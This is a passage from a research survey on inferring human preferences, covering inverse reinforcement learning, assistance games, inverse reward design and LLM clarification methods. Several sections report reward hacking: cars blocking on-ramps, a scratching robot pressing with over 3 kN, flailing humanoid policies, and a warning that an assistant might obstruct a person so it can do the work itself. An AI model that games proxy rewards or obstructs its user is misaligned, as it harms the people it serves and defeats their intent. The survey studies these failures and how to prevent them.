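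*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes versions of inverse reinforcement learning built for hyperbolic discounters and for risk-averse people. It also describes an empirical study which found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Other researchers tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

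What people say, and how they treat a robot, can also be evidence of what they want. The tenant may say that B is cold and that they stay only because moving is a nuisance, and someone may switch off a robot or write down an objective for it. But speech and writing are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. A perverse hater of B might also lie about the flat. The tenant's complaint is evidence against their loving B only if the designer assumes that people usually mean what they say. That is much safer than assuming that every renewed lease was a considered choice. Combining sources is useful mainly because each can correct mistakes that come from the assumptions behind another.

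### How wrong the model of the person can be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) assume unlimited observations and ask when a wrong model still leads to a good reward function. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model recovers a reward function with the right optimal behaviour whenever the action a person takes most often in each state is the best one for them. People who make random slips usually meet this condition, but those with strong habits or biases may not.

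Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder. The Boltzmann-rational model still gives the right ranking if β is wrong, but not if it has any other error. With unlimited data and no fixed scale, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. β had a large effect on the designer's beliefs about the flats because that designer saw only one choice and required the two weights to add up to one.

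In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the ranking of policies. They had presumed otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. However small the error in the discount factor, this distance can reach 0.5, which they consider very large.

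For example, suppose a person's true discount factor γ is 0.90, and an action gives them a reward of 90 now and −100 one step later. They are indifferent to it. A designer who assumes γ is 0.91 may explain this indifference by inferring rewards of 91 and −100. An assistant that also plans with 0.91 will behave sensibly in the same situation, because the two errors cancel. But if someone corrects its discount factor to 0.90, the action will seem to be worth 91 − 90 = 1, and the assistant will prefer it to anything worth less than 1. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger.

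Small errors about the effects of actions can do similar damage. If taking a road gives a reward of 100 when it is dry and −100 when it is flooded, the expected reward is 0 when the chance of flooding is 50%, but 2 when the chance is 49%.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the reward function. In some cases this matters less than it sounds. With β = 1, a person who prefers one option by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred preference. Acting on the reversed preference would lose that person only 0.01 in utility, but the error counts as a complete reversal because the distance measure ignores the strength of preferences.

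These are worst cases over every possible reward function. Restricting the hypothesis space to a few weights, as with the flats, may help by excluding the functions that cause these problems, provided that it doesn't also exclude the true one. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking what it has learned and combining it with other sources of data.

### When the person knows that a machine is learning

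Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if they were alone. Someone working beside a robot can instead choose actions that show it what they want. An assistance game models this. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. Both try to maximise

expected total of γᵗ·R(sₜ, person's action, assistant's action; θ).

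The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Researchers originally called this model a hidden-goal Markov decision process or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games give an assistant better incentives than training it on raters' approval. The assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. It also has a reason to ask a question or wait when it is unsure, because a wrong guess lowers its reward.

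*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves the person helpless. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one more block to place. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

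Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person, who wants the wide shape, places a block at the side. The robot assumes that the person is acting as if alone. Someone building the wide shape would certainly place the block at the side. Someone building the tall shape could place either block first, so they would do this half the time. The robot's new belief in the wide shape is

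0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person had placed a block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and placed its own block at the side. Either way, the robot completes the tall shape and the person cannot stop it. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, even if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

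Now suppose the person anticipates how this robot will react, and that the robot's own choices are slightly random, with β = 1. The average score from each first move is then:

| Person's block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better by placing a block on top, because that removes the robot's uncertainty about the goal. A block at the side therefore indicates the wide shape. A robot that follows this reasoning can be certain of the goal after one move, whatever it believed at first.

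Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in the limit where the person and the robot are perfectly rational. The proof assumes that each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares, and that signalling does not reduce the person's utility. Their method takes little computation per goal, but it has to list all the goals.

The robot can infer the wrong goal if the person isn't trying to signal. Someone who wants the tall shape but carelessly starts at the side will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads actions as signals is at least more responsive to the person, who can learn to steer it. Their experiments were calculations on the two-shape example, so they don't show whether real people would learn to steer the robot.

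### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds one of nine kinds of block or air. Only the person, not the assistant, can see the blueprint. Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 if it makes the match worse.

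PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them before it could learn to predict the blueprint. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a search through possible moves with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how well the game is going. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.

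To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one it picks an action for the assistant, samples a likely response from the person and computes the resulting building. It scores each step by averaging over its predictions of the blueprint. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold a plank, placing one there scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The program favours actions that lead to high totals, and training adjusts the network to suggest those actions sooner. The network can also learn from its wrong predictions during training, because the blueprint is available afterwards.

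Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

This version of PPO earned reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could learn to obstruct the person so that it can do the work itself.

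The assistant has to train with a simulated person because it needs far more practice than real people could provide. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Some chose actions to maximise reward, with or without noise. Others imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. A third kind, called piKL, combined imitation with planning. The table shows the best version of each imitation method. Lower prediction error means the simulation gave higher probability to what people did.

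| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants trained with them also performed worst when paired with the other simulations. The imitation model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL for the final assistant because it predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation model and built at about human speed.

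In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied so that practice would not favour any condition. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others in that row.

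Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to AssistanceZero. The researchers gave participants their blueprints, so they knew each person's goal as well as their actions, and could learn how people act on a known goal. Someone who only watches a tenant rent a flat lacks that information. The researchers also knew what kinds of house to expect, because the training and test houses came from the same collection. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation with a chatbot as an assistance game, with messages as actions. Developers would then need a realistic simulation of users and a collection of tasks that resemble what users want.

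### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

An assistant might instead learn from repeated interactions with one person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a game with T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no shared understanding of what the person's actions mean, so they have to develop one as they play.

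Finding the best code can take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a tenant can press one of several buttons, and the assistant must choose which flat each button will fetch. If w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, a single button that fetches B gives an average utility of 0.60. If two buttons already fetch A and C, adding a third that fetches B raises the average only from 0.70 to 0.71. For problems with such diminishing returns, efficient algorithms can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in their game unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

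In their algorithms, the person rarely changes the plan for what each action should mean, while the assistant adapts quickly to the current plan. The total shortfall from this 63% benchmark grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the two agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, which averages 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds.

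The guarantee has demanding conditions. The number of preferences and actions must be limited, and the preferences can change between rounds but not in response to what the assistant does. The person must also follow the algorithm, and after every round the assistant must see the reward, which is the person's actual utility for what just happened. A shop that sees its own profit from each sale could meet that last condition, but an assistant serving a tenant would have to rely on something like a rating, which brings problems of scale and honesty.

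## Reading a written objective as evidence of intent

People can also write down what they want as a formula for a program to maximise, which researchers call reward design. The user or a designer working for them may write the formula. It is a proxy objective, which stands in for what its author wants and may differ from it.

People usually write objectives by trial and error. They write a formula, watch what the program does and revise the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. They answered for eight publications, all of which had used some version of this process.

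Trial and error checks a formula only in the situations the author tries. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice sets up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 nonstop flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the program picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one on its next search.

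A formula can also reward a proxy, something that usually accompanies the goal. A designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and the cars might then keep motorway speeds high by blocking the on-ramps. Getting a high proxy score in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Rewarding a step towards the goal is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes a program stay at that step forever.

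### From one formula to many possible objectives

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the formula as evidence about the author's true objective. They assume that the author chose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment, meaning the situations the author had in mind. The inference has four steps:

1. For each proxy the author could have written, work out what the robot would do in the training environment if it maximised that proxy.
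2. For each candidate true objective r, calculate how much reward that behaviour would earn under r. Call this V(proxy, r).
3. Assume that the author is more likely to write proxies with a higher V:
   P(proxy | r) = exp(β·V(proxy, r)) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(β·V(proxy′, r)), summing over every proxy the author could have written.
4. Apply Bayes' rule: P(r | proxy) ∝ P(r)·P(proxy | r).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with writing a formula as the action. A larger β means a more skilful author.

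Dividing by the normalising term Z(r) cancels any constant added to the reward of every possible behaviour. Without this term, an objective that added 100 to every reward would seem far more probable, although the author's choice is no evidence for it.

Z(r) is hard to compute because it sums over all possible proxies. Weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many proxies, and finding V for each one means solving a planning problem. The sum is also different for every candidate r. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other runs inverse reinforcement learning, treating the proxy's training behaviour as if the author had demonstrated it β times.

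### The lava example

Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target. On her training map, it can cross six squares of dirt or four of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. She doesn't think about lava, so its weight stays at 0.

Suppose the robot considers two weights for grass (−3 and −1) and three for lava (−10, 0 and +10). All six combinations are equally likely to be the true objective, Alice could have written any of them as the proxy, and β = 1. Proxies with −3 for grass make the robot take the dirt route, and those with −1 make it take the grass route.

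| True weight of grass | Reward for dirt route | Reward for grass route | Chance of writing Alice's proxy | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −12 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The robot learns much about grass but nothing about lava. Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect V or Z. Each of the three possible lava weights therefore keeps its probability of one third, even though Alice wrote 0.

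On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and two of lava, or go round on eight squares of dirt:

| True weight of lava | Reward for crossing | Reward for going round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's formula literally crosses the lava. A robot that is uncertain about the true reward but maximises its average also crosses, because the average weight of lava is 0. Uncertainty therefore doesn't protect the robot unless it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here goes round the lava.

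Worst-case planning needs a reference point because rewards have no natural zero. If the robot measures rewards relative to going round the lava, crossing it scores −14, 6 or 26, and the robot goes round because the worst case is −14. If it measures them relative to crossing, going round scores 14, −6 or −26, and the robot crosses because the worst case is −26. Of the three reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour on the training map worked best.

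Their experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing, and measured how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a ready-made feature for lava, the cautious robot entered it much less often than a literal one. In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in testing some lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The formula used one sensor, but using the other would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

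A harder version described each square by 50 numbers and had no lava feature. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava when the reward was fitted directly to those numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated all the proxies themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real people make when they write a reward.

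### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case planner also avoids good things it has not seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. If the two unfamiliar squares are worth +10 each, the robot earns 26 less reward by going round them. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the objective's author to be essential.

A designer can also make the robot less cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies a formula for language models that replaces an uncertain reward r with

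−T·log(average of exp(−r/T)).

A very large T gives the ordinary average, and a T near zero gives the worst case. For the lava crossing, T = 10 gives −12.4, so the robot goes around the lava. T = 50 gives −4.6, so it crosses. The paper cites evidence that pessimistic ways of combining several reward models reduce reward hacking. But someone has to choose T, and the right choice depends on whether unfamiliar things are more often lava or gold.

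### A separate proxy for each environment

A formula that works in one situation often breaks in another, so authors spend time going back and forth. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the author write a separate proxy for each environment. They call this independent reward design, and combine the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods:

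P(r | all proxies) ∝ P(r) × P(proxy₁ | r, environment₁) × P(proxy₂ | r, environment₂) × …

The proxies can differ and still be consistent with each other. Suppose an author wants a program to choose flat B from a list of B and C, and also from a list of A and B. The author writes w = 0.9 for the first list and w = 0.4 for the second, and both work. If the author makes no errors, the first choice shows that w should be above 0.41 and the second that it should be below 0.57. Any weight in that range works for both lists, whereas the average of the two proxies, 0.65, would make the program choose A from the second.

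Ratner and colleagues compared designing a reward independently for each environment with writing one formula for all environments. Thirty people designed rewards for grid maps and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants saw a target path and adjusted sliders to reproduce it. On average, independent design took 51.4% less time, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found it easier.

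The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the author had to balance them all at once anyway, and the two methods performed about equally. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Unlike these participants, real authors also have to decide what good behaviour looks like.

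Multiplying likelihoods can give badly wrong results if the model of the author is inaccurate. Suppose one source of evidence gives the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 probabilities of about 98%, 2% and 0.01%, and another gives them the same probabilities in reverse order. If the three weights start out equally likely, multiplying gives w = 0.5 a probability of 67%, although each source gave it only about 2%. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that the system should become less certain when this happens, since at least one source must have assigned high probability to a wrong weight.

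For example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. She can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant consider objectives that favour each of the four flights, and ask her before booking. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, looks for objectives that fit behaviour between what her request and her past bookings recommend. Where the two sources agree, the method should stay fairly certain, so that a household robot doesn't have to ask whether to use soap on the dishes. This makes the robot more useful, but leaves it vulnerable to any mistake that both sources share.

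### Letting the system choose the next test

An author's final formula shows which behaviour they like best in training, but little about how they rank the rest. Mindermann and colleagues' active inverse reward design learns more about that ranking by asking the author to choose among a few formulas. To find out about overnight flights, the program might offer Alice one formula that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime one. Neither is the best flight available, so she would not have compared them while tuning her own formula. If the flights are otherwise alike and she picks the second formula, she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

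The program chooses the set of proxies with the largest expected information gain. Because the author picks from a short list, Z has only a few terms. Alternatively, the program can ask the author to set one or two weights while it holds the others fixed.

In simulations with flights described by 20 features, as few as five questions, each asking for a choice from a small set of proxies, led to better choices in new situations than a single choice from all 10,000 proxies. Larger sets did better at first. The simulated authors made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed, which real authors would not.

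Active questioning can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. If the map has no lava, for example, choices among proxies there give no information about the weight of lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the system propose new environments. The system picks the environment where the designer's next formula should be most informative, shows the behaviour the current formula would produce there, and asks for a revision.

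In a test of this method, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Their formulas caused fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when they worked on the environments the method proposed than when they worked on random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the proposed environments exposed near misses that broke none of the test rules. The method still depends on a simulator that can generate the situations the car will meet.

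### When the assumptions about the author fail

The robot must know which environments the objective's author had in mind. If it wrongly believed that Alice's training map included a shortcut across lava, it would conclude that she had watched it cross and was satisfied. It would then treat the zero she assigned to lava as strong evidence that lava is harmless.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the author's formula produces nearly optimal behavior in training. In the lava example, the probability that grass has a weight of −3 rises to 0.89 if β = 1, but only to 0.59 if β = 0.1. A robot that sets β too high overestimates the author's skill and will be too confident in a bad formula. The method also assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't account for an author who consistently underestimates a danger.

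Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study cases where the proxy formula leads to very poor behaviour even in the environment it was written for. They keep the formula and add a correction, learned by having a person compare what the program does under the current formula with what a safer, existing policy does. Where the original formula ranks behaviours as the person does, training keeps the correction close to zero. Where the rankings differ, training mainly lowers the reward of the worse behaviour, because people who write reward formulas more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour.

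On a set of reward-hacking tests, this method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. A simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model made the comparisons, so the study replaces the assumption of a good author with that of a fairly reliable judge.

Finally, the hypothesis space must contain the true objective or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of the three is unlikely to capture what Alice wants, however carefully the robot reasons. Mindermann and colleagues simulated authors who cared about combinations of features. When the program assumed a simple weighted sum, it became confident in the wrong objective and chose poorly in new environments. An author who notices a missing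 feature can add it, but He and Dragan's system must then recompute its beliefs from all the earlier formulas.

### Formulas written by language models

Language models now write many reward functions for robots. In a typical system, the model writes several as code, a learning program trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), one system, Eureka, wrote rewards that outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

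*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these systems and found that high scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On tasks with a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The only two raters were also authors on the paper, but people are unlikely to disagree about behaviour such as frantic flailing.

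Some systems have an AI model judge the behaviour from images instead of using the benchmark score, as *RDA* (2026) does to work out why a policy is failing. But images don't always show what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks assisting patients, where success can depend on forces that can't be seen.

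These reward functions are also weaker evidence of what a person wants. If a system selects a formula because it scores well on a benchmark, inverse reward design would recover what the benchmark measures. The person may have contributed only a task description, which usually specifies what to achieve but leaves out much of how to do it.

### How much an author would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that no practical amount of specification would make a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable system that is judged only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy must contain at least

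(1/p) × D(s, e) bits of information about the true objective.

Here s is the lowest acceptable average reward, and e is roughly the reward that would result if the system maximised an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and e. The term p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, the author needs many backup outcomes in case the preferred ones are impossible.

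The bound can be modest. With s = 0.5 and e = 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the total is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer than this, and Marklund and colleagues think they are. In their example of an AI system that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the author might need millions or billions of them.

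The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences are more structured, since someone who wants to avoid one blackout will want to avoid most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with equal value and argue that the bound could remain large, but they still assume that one group's value reveals nothing about another's.

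They suggest reducing the risk by limiting how strongly the system optimises, or by updating the objective while the system works. They prove that with the right limit, even a proxy containing little information can be useful. Their bound applies to objectives fixed in advance, so it does not cover a robot that stops at the edge of the lava and asks Alice about it.

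## Refining a request through conversation

A system that asks a user about their preferences has to phrase the question and interpret the reply. Designers used to fix the attributes and question templates in advance. A language model can ask about anything, and the user can give an answer that fits no template, such as "somewhere my mother could come to stay".

What the system learns can also take several forms. For a tenant, it could be the transcript of the conversation, a rule such as "nothing above the second floor", a few written guesses about what the tenant wants with a probability for each, or numbers like the weight w. Each can serve as a utility function because a program can use it to score a flat. With a transcript, though, nobody can write down the hypothesis space. The language model scores each flat directly from the text, and what it has learned about how people talk replaces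 an explicit response model.

### Letting the model ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a user and then predicts the user's judgements from the transcript. In the paper's example, a reader writes that they like science news and dislike finance, but mentions playing tennis and reading a lot about it only when the model asks about hobbies.

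The researchers tried three kinds of question. The model could invent an article and ask whether the user would like it, ask a yes/no question, or ask an open one, such as what the user does in their free time. Each of 388 people spent up to five minutes on one method and one task, then judged a set of test cases:

- Articles: which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read.
- Moral reasoning: in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
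- Email addresses: which of 54 strings are valid addresses. Here the model had to learn what the person believed, rather than what they wanted.

For comparison, some participants wrote a one-paragraph prompt describing their preferences, and others labelled real articles. A method scored higher if the model gave more probability to each person's actual judgements and improved earlier in the five minutes. Open questions scored higher than written prompts on articles and email addresses, and about the same on moral reasoning. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less, especially when they only had to say yes or no.

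The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, repeated itself or lost track of the task when people talked to it freely, so the researchers restricted each conversation to one kind of question. For email addresses, only questions about example addresses did significantly better than asking the person nothing.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

GATE has no rule for deciding whether another question is worth the user's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, supply one with a method called REVOIR. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and weighs the value of information against the trouble of answering. A language model carries out each step:

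1. It reads the conversation and writes down a few guesses about what the user wants.
2. It scores how well each guess fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to one.
3. It drafts one or more actions, scores each against every guess, and takes the weighted average. The best average, minus any cost, is the value of acting now.
4. It drafts several questions. For each one, it picks a guess according to the weights, simulates the answer of a user who wants that, revises the guesses and looks for the best action again. The average result, minus the cost of reading and answering, is the value of asking.
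5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts. When the user replies, it starts again from the first step.

Suppose a tenant asks for "a flat that suits my job", and the assistant has two guesses about what this means:

| What the tenant wants | Weight | Score of a flat near the office | Score of a flat with a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short commute | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
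| Room to work at home | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Recommending the flat near the office straight away has an expected utility of 0.62. If the assistant first asks "Will you be working from home?", a clear answer lets it recommend a flat with a utility of 0.9, whether the answer is yes or no. If reading and answering the question reduces the user's utility by 0.05, asking has an expected utility of 0.85, so the assistant asks.

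The decision changes if the tenant can easily reject a suggestion. If the assistant immediately suggests the flat near the office, the tenant accepts it 60% of the time. Otherwise, the tenant makes a correction, which also reduces the utility by 0.05, and gets the flat with a study. The average utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88, so suggesting a flat is now better than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran an experiment on ambiguous factual questions, comparing how much clarification each method needed, including both questions and corrections. REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification when users could correct the answers.

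REVOIR was also tested on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a policy fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples it satisfied about 50%, so they accounted for roughly half of its lead.

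Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did not ask for clarification more often when they reasoned for longer. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and use little of it to decide whether to ask.

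All the users in these experiments were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead and considers only a handful of guesses, which may all omit something the user needs. If the tenant is a drummer who needs a soundproof room and no guess mentions noise, the weights will still add up to one, so they won't show that this need is missing.

### Writing the answers down as rules

An assistant that serves the same person every day needs a lasting record of their preferences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, which turns a conversation into a short list of written rules. CLIPR starts with example requests and possible responses to them. If the request is for a drink to go with a sandwich, the responses might be iced green tea, water and coffee. A language model looks for a difference between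 the responses, such as temperature, that the conversation hasn't settled, and asks the user about it. It keeps asking until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, and then writes the rules.

In one conversation from CLIPR's user study, the system asked whether the participant liked drinks with a meal cold or hot. The participant replied "Cold, always", and CLIPR wrote the rule "Always serve drinks cold." A rule like this is easier to read and correct than a transcript. But it omits "with a meal", so an assistant that followed it would also serve coffee cold between meals.

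CLIPR has a second stage to repair such mistakes. It tracks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. If accuracy on the latest batch of decisions falls unusually far below the average so far, the language model assesses whether the rules are at fault, and may generate another question for the user and a proposed revision. CLIPR adopts the revision only if it does at least as well as the current rules on the decisions made since those rules took effect.

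Hyk and Saisubramanian make three assumptions:

- The user's preferences stay the same while the system is in use. Revisions are for correcting misunderstandings, so CLIPR isn't designed for someone whose tastes change.
- A small set of example requests and possible actions is available beforehand and covers the attributes that matter. If every drink in the examples is cold, CLIPR has no reason to ask about temperature.
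- After each decision, the user says whether it was right and, if not, what they would have preferred.

The last assumption is a lot to expect of users, and the check on revisions depends on it. In one test, a simulated user gave misleading answers to CLIPR's follow-up questions, and CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting revisions. But the check still used the correct choice for every past decision. A real user who is confused during the conversation might be just as confused when judging those decisions.

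The table compares CLIPR's accuracy with that of GATE and of CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections. The first three rows show averages over four language models, with another model simulating the user. The last two rows come from a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, in which CLIPR and GATE were limited to five questions before making decisions.

| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
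| AmbiK: ambiguous kitchen requests | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Housekeep: where to put household objects | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Mobile Manipulation: which object to fetch | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| User study, familiar scenarios | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| User study, unfamiliar scenarios | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Each simulated test used one invented set of preferences, so the tests measure whether a method can recover that set but give little evidence of how it copes with the variety of real people. In the user study, the unfamiliar scenarios involved new objects, new dietary needs or settings outside the kitchen. CLIPR's lead over CIPHER on these scenarios was statistically significant, but its two-point lead over GATE was not, so a plain transcript may work about as well as rules in new situations. All three methods scored higher on the unfamiliar scenarios than on the familiar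 ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones were no harder.

Rules have practical advantages even where they are no more accurate. Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences. In the simulations, one language model could often use rules written by another, so changing the model doesn't always require questioning the user again.

### Turning remarks into numbers

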